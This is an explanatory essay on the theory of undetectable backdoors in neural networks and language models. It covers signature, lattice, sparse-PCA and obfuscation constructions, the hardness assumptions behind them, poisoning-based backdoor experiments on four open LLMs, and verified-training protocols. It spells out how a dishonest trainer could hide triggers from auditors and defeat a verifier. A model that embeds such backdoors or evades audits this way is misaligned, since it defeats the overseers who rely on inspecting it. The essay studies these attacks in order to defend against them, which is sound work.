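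Even if the conjecture is true, V might not protect the bank. V must reject nearly all random circuits, but Snoogle doesn't have to choose its circuit at random. The Alignment Research Center describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no discernible structure. Only about 2ⁿ cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking the property, so such a circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit that has P. If V can't distinguish these circuits from the other 63%, it will accept the others too. A dishonest trainer could then pick a circuit of this kind with a bad input it knows about, and supply the same advice as an honest trainer would.

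Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC formulated it in 2023, after finding that a similar statement about triangles in random graphs was true for an uninteresting reason. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, but still thinks that researchers could find a specific V that seems to work.

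ARC has since concentrated on estimating how often a network will fail. It wants to predict a network's behaviour from its structure more accurately than random sampling can, including failures that haven't appeared in any sample. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the search for explanations that would make this possible "an ambitious bet". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the procedure ARC hopes to develop. Researchers would monitor training, record structure as the model acquires it, and turn the record into advice for an algorithm that estimates the probability of catastrophic failure. A verifier who receives only the finished weights would have to do without that record or trust the trainer's copy.

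## Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

Nobody has proved any of the hardness assumptions behind the undetectable backdoors. Cryptographers believe them because many people have tried and failed to solve the underlying problems. In 2026 people began using AI systems to work on these problems, with some success, so it matters which theorem depends on which problem.

| Backdoor | What the detector sees | What the proof assumes |
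|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random cosine neurons | All weights | GapSVP or SIVP is hard, even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU neurons | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard, because planted clique is |
| Compressing first layer | All weights | Nothing for secrecy; hard lattice problems for the key's advantage |
| Obfuscated networks | All weights | Secure indistinguishability obfuscation, among other things |

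The table omits the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, because the backdoor proofs do not depend on it. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. The proofs need only the weaker assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves certain problems, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still far slower than polynomial. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) grows more slowly than 2ⁿ, but at n = 1,024 it is still about 2¹⁰². Researchers have since used the refutation to attack some lattices on ordinary computers, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, describes those attacks as only slightly faster than exponential (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026).

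### One-way functions

The signature backdoor has the safest assumption in the table. It requires only that a one-way function exists, so breaking one signature scheme would not invalidate the theorem.

One such break became public in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from a researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours. The attack exploits a symmetry, a non-obvious way of mapping HAWK's lattice onto itself. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could attack the scheme, but had not established whether finding one was feasible.

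For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of steps needed to recover the signing key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, recovery would take under five minutes instead of 585 years. The attack applies only to HAWK and still takes exponential time, and doubling the key size restores the old level of security. If Snoogle had built its backdoor on HAWK-256, it would need a new backdoor, perhaps one based on hash functions instead of lattices.

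The same post reports progress against AES, the most widely used cipher and a natural candidate for a one-way function. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones, but it leaves the full cipher unbroken. It works on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds and requires the attacker to obtain encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

But if one-way functions turned out not to exist, a verifier limited to queries would gain little, because the toy backdoor already evades it without any hardness assumption. Snoogle would still lose the other properties that signatures provide. A customer with one cleaned profile might be able to make more, and an auditor who found the signature check in the weights might be able to forge a trigger and demonstrate the backdoor to the bank.

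### Lattices with and without structure

The random-features backdoor assumes that lattice problems are hard, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices. *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026), a Chinese-language analysis, reports that the papers run to 541 pages, that an internal research version of Claude discovered the results, and that all 132 main theorems have machine-checked proofs. The longest paper gives a quantum algorithm for module lattices, a structured kind that underlies two NIST standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures.

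Each vector in such a lattice consists of k blocks of n numbers. If you rotate every block by one place and change the sign of the number that wraps around, you get another vector in the lattice. With n = 4, the block (1, 5, 0, 2) becomes (−2, 1, 5, 0). Designers like this structure because it saves space. An unstructured LWE system with 512 unknowns and 512 equations needs a table of 262,144 random numbers. A structured system of the same size, with k = 2 and n = 256, needs only 1,024 because the rotations generate the rest.

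The structure also helps an attacker. One unusually short vector brings its rotated copies with it, and together they span a part of the lattice that is denser than the rest. As 每日天使 explains, the new algorithm divides the lattice into layers by density, and the secret lies in the densest one. Ignoring polynomial factors, CIRG gives the running time as

| n^(poly(k) · log n) |

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, meaning more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. At n = 1,024, for comparison, n³ is 2³⁰, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰ and 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

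Just before the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", while unstructured ones apparently remained unbroken. Tsai (2026) quotes Aaronson's later update in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, which adds that the computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of k. Aaronson thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the scaling with k.

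The backdoor proof doesn't use module lattices. Bruna and colleagues' reduction starts from arbitrary lattices and assumes only that some of them are hard, so the theorem would survive even if every module lattice were easy. Nor could Snoogle have used the structured kind to save space. An honest trainer draws each vector gᵢ independently, and an auditor would notice at once if g₂ were a rotated copy of g₁. (If the bank had agreed to a faster training method that uses rotated copies, a backdoor for that method might well depend on structured lattices, and the new algorithm would matter.)

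The running time also suggests why the attack doesn't carry over to unstructured lattices. An unstructured lattice has no large blocks, so nearly all of its dimension is in k, and the running time grows exponentially with k. But the main paper's title also mentions "integral lattices", whose vectors all have whole-number inner products. Scaling turns any lattice with whole-number or fractional coordinates into an integral lattice, so an algorithm that was fast on all integral lattices would break unstructured systems too. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured.

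CIRG goes further and counts the results as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. According to 每日天使's summary, another of the papers reduces finding an approximately shortest vector to SIVP and, if the solver has a quantum computer, also to GapSVP. For the random-features theorem, this means that an efficient detector would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors, up to some loss in the approximation factor. The theorem can therefore rest on the difficulty of finding short vectors, the task that people have attacked most directly.

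Earlier in the year, Simon (2026) made a more threatening claim in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. The algorithm, combined with known reductions, would have solved LWE and approximated shortest vectors in every lattice. The claim apparently failed. The blogger fprox later updated the answer in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* to "No!", and neither Aaronson nor CIRG treats unstructured lattices as broken.

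If Simon had been right, the original white-box proof would no longer have ruled out detectors, because a detector would imply only a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would already have existed. But the bank has no large quantum computer. The 2022 reduction from ordinary LWE avoids the quantum step, so it could still have ruled out detectors that run on the bank's machines, provided that lattice problems stayed hard for ordinary computers.

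### Planted clique

The ReLU backdoor depends on sparse PCA being hard, and the evidence for that comes from planted clique, the problem of detecting a secretly added group of K mutual friends among N people. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 21 September 2026) describes the current state of the problem. Every known polynomial-time algorithm needs K to be at least of order √N.

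Kunisky and Mao's own algorithms lower the constant in front of √N. An earlier method needs K to be about 0.61√N and runs in roughly N² steps, while one of the new ones needs only 0.33√N and runs in about N^2.37 steps. Taken at face value for N = 10,000, this lowers the required clique size from 61 people to 34. Even smaller constants are possible if the running time grows as a higher power of N, but none of these algorithms works for cliques that grow more slowly than √N. Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms, including statistical-query algorithms, perform poorly in that range. Kunisky and Mao still describe the conjecture as widely believed.

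Planted clique is nonetheless a weaker foundation than lattices, because an algorithm already solves it in quasi-polynomial time. The largest clique that arises by chance has only about 2 log₂ N members, so a detector can check every group slightly larger than this and answer "planted" if it finds one in which all the members are friends with each other. There are at most N^O(log N) such groups, which gives the quasi-polynomial running time.

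With N = 1,000, for example, a group of 20 mutual friends almost never arises by chance. A search for one can start with single people and extend only groups that are already cliques. In a typical random graph, it would visit about 280 billion groups, instead of all of the roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20, and one computer could do this in hours.

This limits what the ReLU proof can rule out. Its reduction turns a detector into a planted-clique solver, but a detector that takes N^O(log N) time would only give a solver as slow as one that already exists. Security based on planted clique is therefore at most quasi-polynomial. This is compatible with a definition that considers only polynomial-time detectors, but it requires a larger n. For n^(log₂ n) to reach 2¹²⁸, a common target in cryptography, n must be about 2,500, compared with 128 for 2ⁿ.

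The backdoor may be harder to detect than the proof can show. Searching for its secret direction by trying every set of s positions among d inputs takes much longer than quasi-polynomial time when s is a fixed power of d. The algorithm for planted clique doesn't speed up this search.

### Obfuscation and the undisclosed weaknesses

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one the obfuscator rewrote. A theorem about deeper networks uses this kind of obfuscation. Goldwasser and colleagues had warned in 2022 that its guarantee alone isn't strong enough for white-box undetectability. This is probably because a network with a backdoor and one without compute different functions, which the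 guarantee doesn't cover.

In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published the first construction from well-studied assumptions. One of those assumptions concerns bilinear maps, which combine points on special elliptic curves in a way that multiplies hidden numbers. A large quantum computer could break this assumption by computing discrete logarithms, which would reveal the hidden numbers. Other proposed constructions avoid bilinear maps but rely on newer lattice assumptions that have had less scrutiny.

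Elliptic curves became a more urgent subject on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in software. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They name no affected scheme and aren't publishing their methods.

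Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the National Security Agency's guidance doesn't describe any algorithm as broken or weakened. It also suggests longer RSA keys as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if RSA were completely broken.

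We can't infer from this whether bilinear maps are safe. If someone could efficiently compute discrete logarithms on every elliptic curve, one of the assumptions behind the 2021 obfuscation construction would be false. If the weakness affects only factoring or certain curves, or speeds up attacks only by a fixed factor, the construction might still be secure. We can infer slightly more about lattices. The standards that the companies say are unaffected rely on module lattices, which are a special case of general lattices, so a practical attack on all lattices would break those standards too.

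### Large n and one particular model

Asymptotic security concerns what happens as n grows, while concrete security concerns how many steps an attack takes at one particular size. Progress against one need not mean comparable progress against the other, as Anthropic's results illustrate. The HAWK attack made a small key practical to break but still takes exponential time. The module-lattice algorithm is a large asymptotic improvement, but at real key sizes it is worse than existing attacks. CIRG estimates that, even under assumptions favourable to the attacker, the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

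One reason is that the improvement appears only as the blocks get longer. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standardised schemes fix the block length at 256, 512 or 1,024, which is far too short for the attack to help. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep it at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, and the new algorithm is slow when security is increased that way.

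The bank's problem is also one of fixed size. It has one network and wants to know how long detection would take. A reduction can answer this only if someone works out its overhead, meaning how much longer the resulting lattice solver takes than the detector:

| detection time ≥ time of the best possible lattice attack / overhead |

Suppose the best possible attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps. With an overhead of 2⁴⁰, any detector needs at least 2⁸⁸ steps, more than the bank can run. With an overhead of 2¹⁰⁰, the proof excludes only detectors that take fewer than 2²⁸ steps, or about a quarter of a second at a billion steps a second. Both overheads could be polynomial in n, so the same asymptotic theorem covers both. The overhead also grows as the detector's advantage shrinks, because the solver has to repeat the test more times. Nobody knows the best possible attack, so in practice cryptographers use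 the best one they have found.

Snoogle's random-features key from the earlier example had n = 100, in a network with 10,000 inputs. The proof offers no protection at that size, because a fast detector would yield a fast solver for lattice problems in 100 dimensions, and computers can already find shortest vectors in lattices of that size.

Snoogle could choose n = 1,000 instead. The key would then change 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs by about 2 each, and its length would rise from 20 to 63. For n to still be the square root of the number of inputs, the network would need a million inputs. A photograph could plausibly have that many, but that is far more than a loan form would have. So for small models, the proof may give a useful guarantee of secrecy only if the trigger is conspicuous.

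### If an assumption fails

The reductions only show how to turn a detector into a solver for the hard problem. If someone solves that problem, the proof no longer rules out a detector, but whether the bank gets one depends on the attack.

A fast way to find short vectors in general lattices would probably also give a fast way to detect the random-features backdoor, at least in networks with enough neurons. LLL fails on pancakes of the thickness Snoogle uses because the whole-number multiples it finds are too large, and a better algorithm could find smaller ones. If that algorithm needed a quantum computer, the bank couldn't use it until one was available.

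A breakthrough on planted clique would help the bank less, because it would remove the main evidence that sparse PCA is hard but would not give it a way to find the secret direction in a ReLU network. A forgery attack on a signature scheme normally starts from the public verification key, which a tester limited to queries never sees. No algorithmic advance would help with the compressing first layer, because the limit on a detector's advantage there holds even with unlimited computing time.

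If an attack does supply a detector, the bank can use it on old models as well as new ones. The National Security Agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later. A bank can likewise store a model's weights now and test them later. Snoogle can't change a copy the bank has already stored, so a backdoor that relies on a hardness assumption has to stay hidden from every algorithm anyone discovers while the evidence still matters.

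## Do the proofs cover deep networks and language models?

The white-box proofs described so far cover networks with one hidden layer and deeper networks whose first layer stays random. Each proof relies on comparing backdoored weights with a distribution of honest weights that is known exactly. Ordinary training adjusts every layer of a deep network, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of the weights it produces. Two groups have avoided this problem by changing the definition of an honest model.

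### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that honest trainers obfuscate their models before delivery. The trainer may use any training method, but must then convert the network into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscate it, and convert the result back into a network.

The conversions reduce accuracy only slightly. If the original network has Lipschitz constant L and the circuit keeps k bits of each input number, the first conversion changes the output by at most L/2ᵏ. With L = 10 and k = 20, this bound is about 0.00001.

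The theorem assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. For any trained network with a finite Lipschitz constant, there is then a backdoor with three properties:

- No efficient detector that reads all the weights has more than a negligible advantage in telling the backdoored network from the honest obfuscated one.
- For any ε > 0 fixed in advance, the key holder can bring the output within ε of a chosen value by changing each input number by at most ε.
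- The backdoor is non-replicable, so customers who have seen triggered inputs can't make new ones.

Unlike the random-cosine backdoor, this backdoor has the third property, and it is also white-box undetectable. Having both partly answers Goldwasser and colleagues' open question, though few people would call the training method natural.

Indistinguishability obfuscation hides which of two equivalent programs, padded to the same size, the programmer started with, such as one that computes (a + b)² and one that computes a² + 2ab + b². A clean classifier and a backdoored one aren't equivalent, so the proof compares three programs of equal size:

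1. The original classifier.
2. The classifier with an extra branch behind a lock that no key opens.
3. The classifier with the same branch behind a lock that one key opens.

Programs 1 and 2 compute the same function because the extra branch never runs, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. Programs 2 and 3 compute different functions, but they differ only in one number inside the lock, which is truly random in program 2 and comes from a pseudorandom generator in program 3. The generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. Anyone who could tell program 2 from program 3 could therefore break the generator.

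The lock in program 2 almost certainly has no key, because very few strings have a seed. A generator that turns 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random string has a seed with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. A detector's advantage in telling program 1 from program 3 is at most the sum of its advantages in telling program 1 from program 2 and program 2 from program 3, and both of those are negligible.

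Without obfuscation, an auditor could read program 3 and see the lock, just as they could see the signature check in Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction. With obfuscation, the auditor can't tell whether there is a lock. Kalavasis and colleagues describe this as reducing white-box access to roughly black-box access. The reduction is only rough because the cryptographers who introduced indistinguishability obfuscation in 2001 also proved that no obfuscator can make every program reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The backdoor proof needs only indistinguishability obfuscation, which is a weaker guarantee.

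In this theorem, the honest model can also be robust, which is probably not the case in the random-cosine theorem. Obfuscation barely changes what a network computes. If a trained network has no adversarial examples near the applications considered, and its scores there stay clear of the decision boundary, the obfuscated version has none there either. The backdoored version has an adversarial example near every refused application. So under the theorem's assumptions, some networks are robust, but no efficient verifier can confirm this from the weights alone. A certificate for the original network wouldn't help by itself, because the bank can't see that the obfuscated network came from it.

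### The price of obfuscation

Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this theorem must contain obfuscated circuits, and obfuscation is far too inefficient to use in practice. Ordinary training doesn't produce such circuits. If the bank and Snoogle had agreed on ordinary training, an obfuscated network would look nothing like what the bank expected, so the bank could reject it without knowing whether it contained a backdoor.

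Kalavasis and colleagues reply that companies have good reasons to obfuscate models, since doing so would protect their designs and make training data harder to extract from the weights, much as software companies ship compiled programs without the source code. This is plausible for a company that wants customers to run a model on their own machines without learning how it works. But companies that want to keep a language model secret usually keep the weights on their own servers, so the verifier has only black-box access anyway. Companies that publish weights generally want others to study and adapt them, which obfuscation would prevent. The bank can also refuse to buy obfuscated models, in which case the theorem no longer applies to the bank.

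The version for language models treats a model as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to probabilities for the next token. Text has no last digits to adjust, so Kalavasis and colleagues must also assume that there is a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt, and a matching function that recovers them. The resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable relative to honestly obfuscated language models.

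The formal definition of a steganographic function requires only that the hidden bits be recoverable. It sets no limit on how much the prompt may change, so the language-model theorem has no counterpart to the small ε in the theorem for classifiers. The language-model theorem also doesn't guarantee non-replicability, which Kalavasis and colleagues leave to future work.

### Is a clean model plus noise a fair baseline?

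*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extends undetectability based on sparse PCA to pre-trained image classifiers by defining the honest distribution as a fixed clean model plus random noise. The noise creates a distribution the proof can use, but honest trainers don't normally add noise to finished weights.

Choudhary and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that whether a model is clean depends only on what it computes. If the noise is too weak to change a clean model's decisions, the noisy model is clean too, and flagging it is a false positive. A detector that avoids these false positives must separate backdoored models from noisy clean ones, which is as hard as sparse PCA. On this view, the noisy models serve as counterexamples even if no one would ever train them.

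In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that the noisy weights are not a naturally occurring distribution. This objection seems right for the bank. The bank needs a detector that rarely raises a false alarm on the models honest trainers actually deliver, even if it is wrong about other clean models someone could construct. If those trainers never add noise, a detector that flags the noise itself could catch the backdoored models. It would also flag noisy clean models, but the bank would never receive any.

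Under the 2022 definition, the backdoor is undetectable relative to training followed by added noise, but the proof leaves open whether it is undetectable relative to training alone. If the clean model is public, anyone can subtract its weights from the delivered ones and see that they differ. Without the clean model, the noise might be hard to find, but the sparse-PCA proof doesn't show that it is.

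The noise also changes the model's decisions on some inputs. Choudhary and colleagues prove that the noisy model makes the same decision as the clean model whenever the clean model's top score leads by a large enough margin, and they assume that nearly all inputs meet this condition. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the two models agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of inputs. A backdoor might affect far fewer than 1% of inputs, so the models could agree this closely on typical inputs and still differ on the ones the backdoor affects.

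In the experiments with ResNet-18, a bank that knew what accuracy to expect could separate most of the backdoored networks from the clean ones with an ordinary accuracy test. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the clean networks averaged 86.8% accuracy both before and after noise was added, while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.6 points for the noisy clean networks and 4.3 for the backdoored ones, so a cut-off at 85% would be three standard deviations below the noisy clean average and about 1.6 above the backdoored average. The guarantee evidently doesn't describe this network at this size, but that doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns very wide networks and only requires a detector's advantage to shrink towards zero. Vision transformers did better, losing only 0.2 points on the same dataset.

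Choudhary and colleagues' proof applies to a distribution that trainers don't use. Eggen and colleagues use a more realistic baseline, comparing their backdoored classifiers with ordinarily trained ones. But they can only conjecture that detection is intractable, because the distribution of weights isn't known for either kind of classifier.

### Can poisoned data install a cryptographic backdoor?

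In all these constructions, the attacker changes the weights or the random numbers directly. Most published backdoor attacks on language models instead poison the training data with examples that pair trigger inputs with the attacker's chosen reply. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method has a limit.

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. A training procedure is poisoning-based if V affects it only through the labels on its training examples. The procedure receives polynomially many examples (xᵢ, V(xᵢ)), with the inputs drawn independently from a distribution D. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random choices must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D with V in mind and may run the training, but must judge whether the backdoor works on inputs from the same D.

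Let B(M, x) = 1 if model M shows the hidden behaviour on input x. Installation succeeds with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if the model fails to show the behaviour on at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and shows it on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Both limits are needed because a model that gave the attacker's reply to every input would respond to every trigger without having learned to distinguish triggers from other inputs.

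A cryptographic backdoor would give the attacker an advantage over the defender, which Kaneko defines for a fixed error rate ε below one half. The attacker must be able to install V efficiently by poisoning, with both error rates at most ε and only a small probability of failure. Every efficient defender with polynomially many labelled examples must have only a negligible probability of finding a rule that disagrees with V on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender therefore needs only a rough approximation of V to succeed.

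The lemma is that installing V by poisoning is the same thing as learning V. Given a labelled sample S, define

| h(x) = B(Train(S), x) |

In words, train a model on S and classify x as a trigger if the model shows the hidden behaviour on it. Then

| Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] |

The proof takes three steps. Train and B both run in polynomial time, so h is efficient. V affects h only through the labels in S, so h is a learning algorithm in the usual sense. h is wrong on a trigger exactly when the model misses it, and wrong on any other input exactly when the model misfires, so averaging the two rates gives the bound. If the model misses 10% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers, h is wrong at most 6% of the time.

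It follows that if poisoning can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can reconstruct it by rerunning the training. It also follows that poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Neither conclusion requires a hardness assumption. Kaneko also derives a general bound on how many examples a defender needs, but it grows with the network's capacity and is too loose to be useful for large language models.

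A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model receives the key as part of its input, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. The result also covers training on human preferences if the poisoned preferences can be computed efficiently from labelled examples.

The rule about hard-to-learn triggers is the more informative consequence. A defender who has the model and can recognise the hidden reply can already test for triggers by running the model on an input and checking for that reply. By definition, this test has the same error rates as the backdoor, however the attacker installed it.

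### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the result on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, the attacker fine-tuned a model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers, and the defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model to detect whether an input was a trigger. The attacker and defender had the same number of labelled examples.

In the first experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Each rule multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added the results, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. For the easy rule, one secret position had weight 1 and the others had weight 0, so only one number mattered. For the hard rule, all 16 weights were random, which makes reconstruction a version of learning with errors.

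The accuracies below are for training data containing 10,000 triggers. Each is the average of accuracy on triggers and accuracy on other inputs, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
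| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were close to guessing on the easy rule, and they improved together as the number of triggers rose. On the hard rule, neither side improved. The attacked models scored between 82% and 87% on the examples they had seen, so training had not simply failed, but they had memorised those examples without finding a rule that worked on new ones.

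Sixteen numbers are far too few for cryptographic security. Kaneko notes that the hard rule is hard here for gradient-based training, which both sides used. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning couldn't install this rule, which is what matters for an attacker who relies on fine-tuning.

The second experiment used ordinary text. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, using sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. For every k, the defender's median was the same as the attacker's or the next size up.

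Those defenders received correct labels. Kaneko then replaced these with labels a defender could obtain, using an existing tool, Piccolo, to search for text likely to produce the hostile reply and taking the labels from the backdoored model's own replies. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The defender also had to specify which reply to search for, which a bank with no particular suspicion wouldn't know.

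Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. On average, attackers and defenders had accuracies of 86% and 84% on the first, 79% and 80% on the second, and 90% and 88% on the third. The original attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that didn't make their rules any harder to learn from labelled examples.

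### What the result on poisoning leaves open

The bank has no labelled triggers. If it had 10,000, it would already know that its model had a backdoor. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a rule from such examples, and it doesn't show that anyone can detect a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident. Both methods are harder when triggers are rare.

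The result also doesn't constrain a trainer like Snoogle, who can change the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. It applies when the trainer is honest and somebody else has poisoned the data, or when a dishonest trainer changes only the labels. Kaneko excludes training inputs optimised to carry information about the rule, and models that consult an outside service to check for triggers.

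*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether an efficient defence exists depends on which functions the attacker can choose. The attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. If the functions in a class are efficiently learnable, an efficient defence exists. The converse is false, and for small decision trees defence is strictly easier than learning. But if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. This attacker chooses the function directly and can choose an obfuscated one. An attacker who can only supply labels has to rely on training to find the function, and this fails if the function is too hard to learn.

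### Which conditions does ordinary language-model training meet?

Goldwasser and colleagues stated their theorem on signature-based backdoors for classifiers, but the argument also works for language models, because a prompt can hold a signature and the proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A verifier that can only query a language model therefore can't rule out such a backdoor.

None of the white-box theorems applies to ordinary language-model training. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem requires discrete inputs, which text provides, but it also requires the first layer to stay random, and training adjusts a language model's first layer. Trainers also don't obfuscate the finished weights. A 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and others places cryptographic checks in a transformer's weights so that no efficient auditor can trigger the hidden behaviour, but according to Eggen and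 colleagues, it falls short of full white-box undetectability. It is an open question whether a backdoor in an ordinarily trained language model can be undetectable to someone who reads the weights, and the absence of a proof doesn't mean that auditors can find such a backdoor.

| Theorem | Model class | Honest baseline | Hardness assumption | Verifier's access | Does ordinary language-model training qualify? |
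|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier with long enough inputs | Any training method | One-way functions exist | Queries | Yes, by the same argument |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine neurons | One hidden layer | Random Gaussian layer, trained vote | GapSVP or SIVP is hard for quantum computers | All weights and training data | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU neurons | One hidden layer | Random Gaussian layer, trained threshold | Sparse PCA is hard | All weights and training data | No |
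| Kalavasis and colleagues, classifiers | Deep networks | Any training, then obfuscation | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | All weights | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | Language models | Any training, then obfuscation | The same, plus a steganographic function | All weights | No, because of the obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Fixed clean model plus noise | Sparse PCA is hard | All weights | No |
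| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with limited distortion and whole-number inputs | Random compressing first layer that training leaves unchanged | None for secrecy; hard lattice problems for the key's advantage | All weights, unlimited time | No |
| Kaneko (reconstruction, not detection) | Any model trained on labelled data | Not needed | None | Labelled triggers and the training procedure | Yes, if the rule enters only through labels |

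## Does checking the training close the gap?

The white-box theorems limit what a verifier can learn from a finished model. They don't cover a verifier who also receives evidence of how the model was trained. Such a verifier can rule out some backdoors that leave no detectable trace in the weights.

The evidence relies on commitments. To commit to a file, Snoogle attaches a long random string, computes a hash of the result and sends the bank only the hash. The hash hides the file, but Snoogle can't later substitute another file, because nobody can feasibly find a second one with the same hash. Verified training then has six steps:

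1. The bank and Snoogle agree on the training code, including the architecture and the number of steps, and commit to it.
2. Snoogle commits to the training data and their order.
3. The two fix a seed, a short random string from which an agreed generator computes every random number the training needs.
4. Snoogle trains the model and commits to the weights at regular checkpoints.
5. Snoogle proves that the final weights follow from the code, data and seed, or someone else reruns steps of the training and compares the results with the checkpoints.
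6. The bank checks that the delivered model matches the last commitment.

### Who chooses the random numbers?

If Snoogle could supply its own random numbers, a backdoored model might pass all six checks. The random-features backdoor changes only the random draws, so a proof that the weights follow from those draws would be correct.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The verifier can supply the randomness, the trainer can prove that it sampled its randomness properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate the randomness by joint coin-flipping.

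The first is the simplest, but anyone else who relies on the model then has to trust the bank, which could plant a backdoor of its own. The second needs a proof about how Snoogle obtained the numbers, because bad numbers can pass every efficient test. Joint coin-flipping avoids both problems, and two parties can do it with a commitment:

1. Snoogle picks a random string, say 1011, and sends the bank a commitment to it.
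2. The bank picks its own random string, say 0110, and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle reveals 1011, and the bank checks it against the commitment.
4. The seed has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, which gives 1101.

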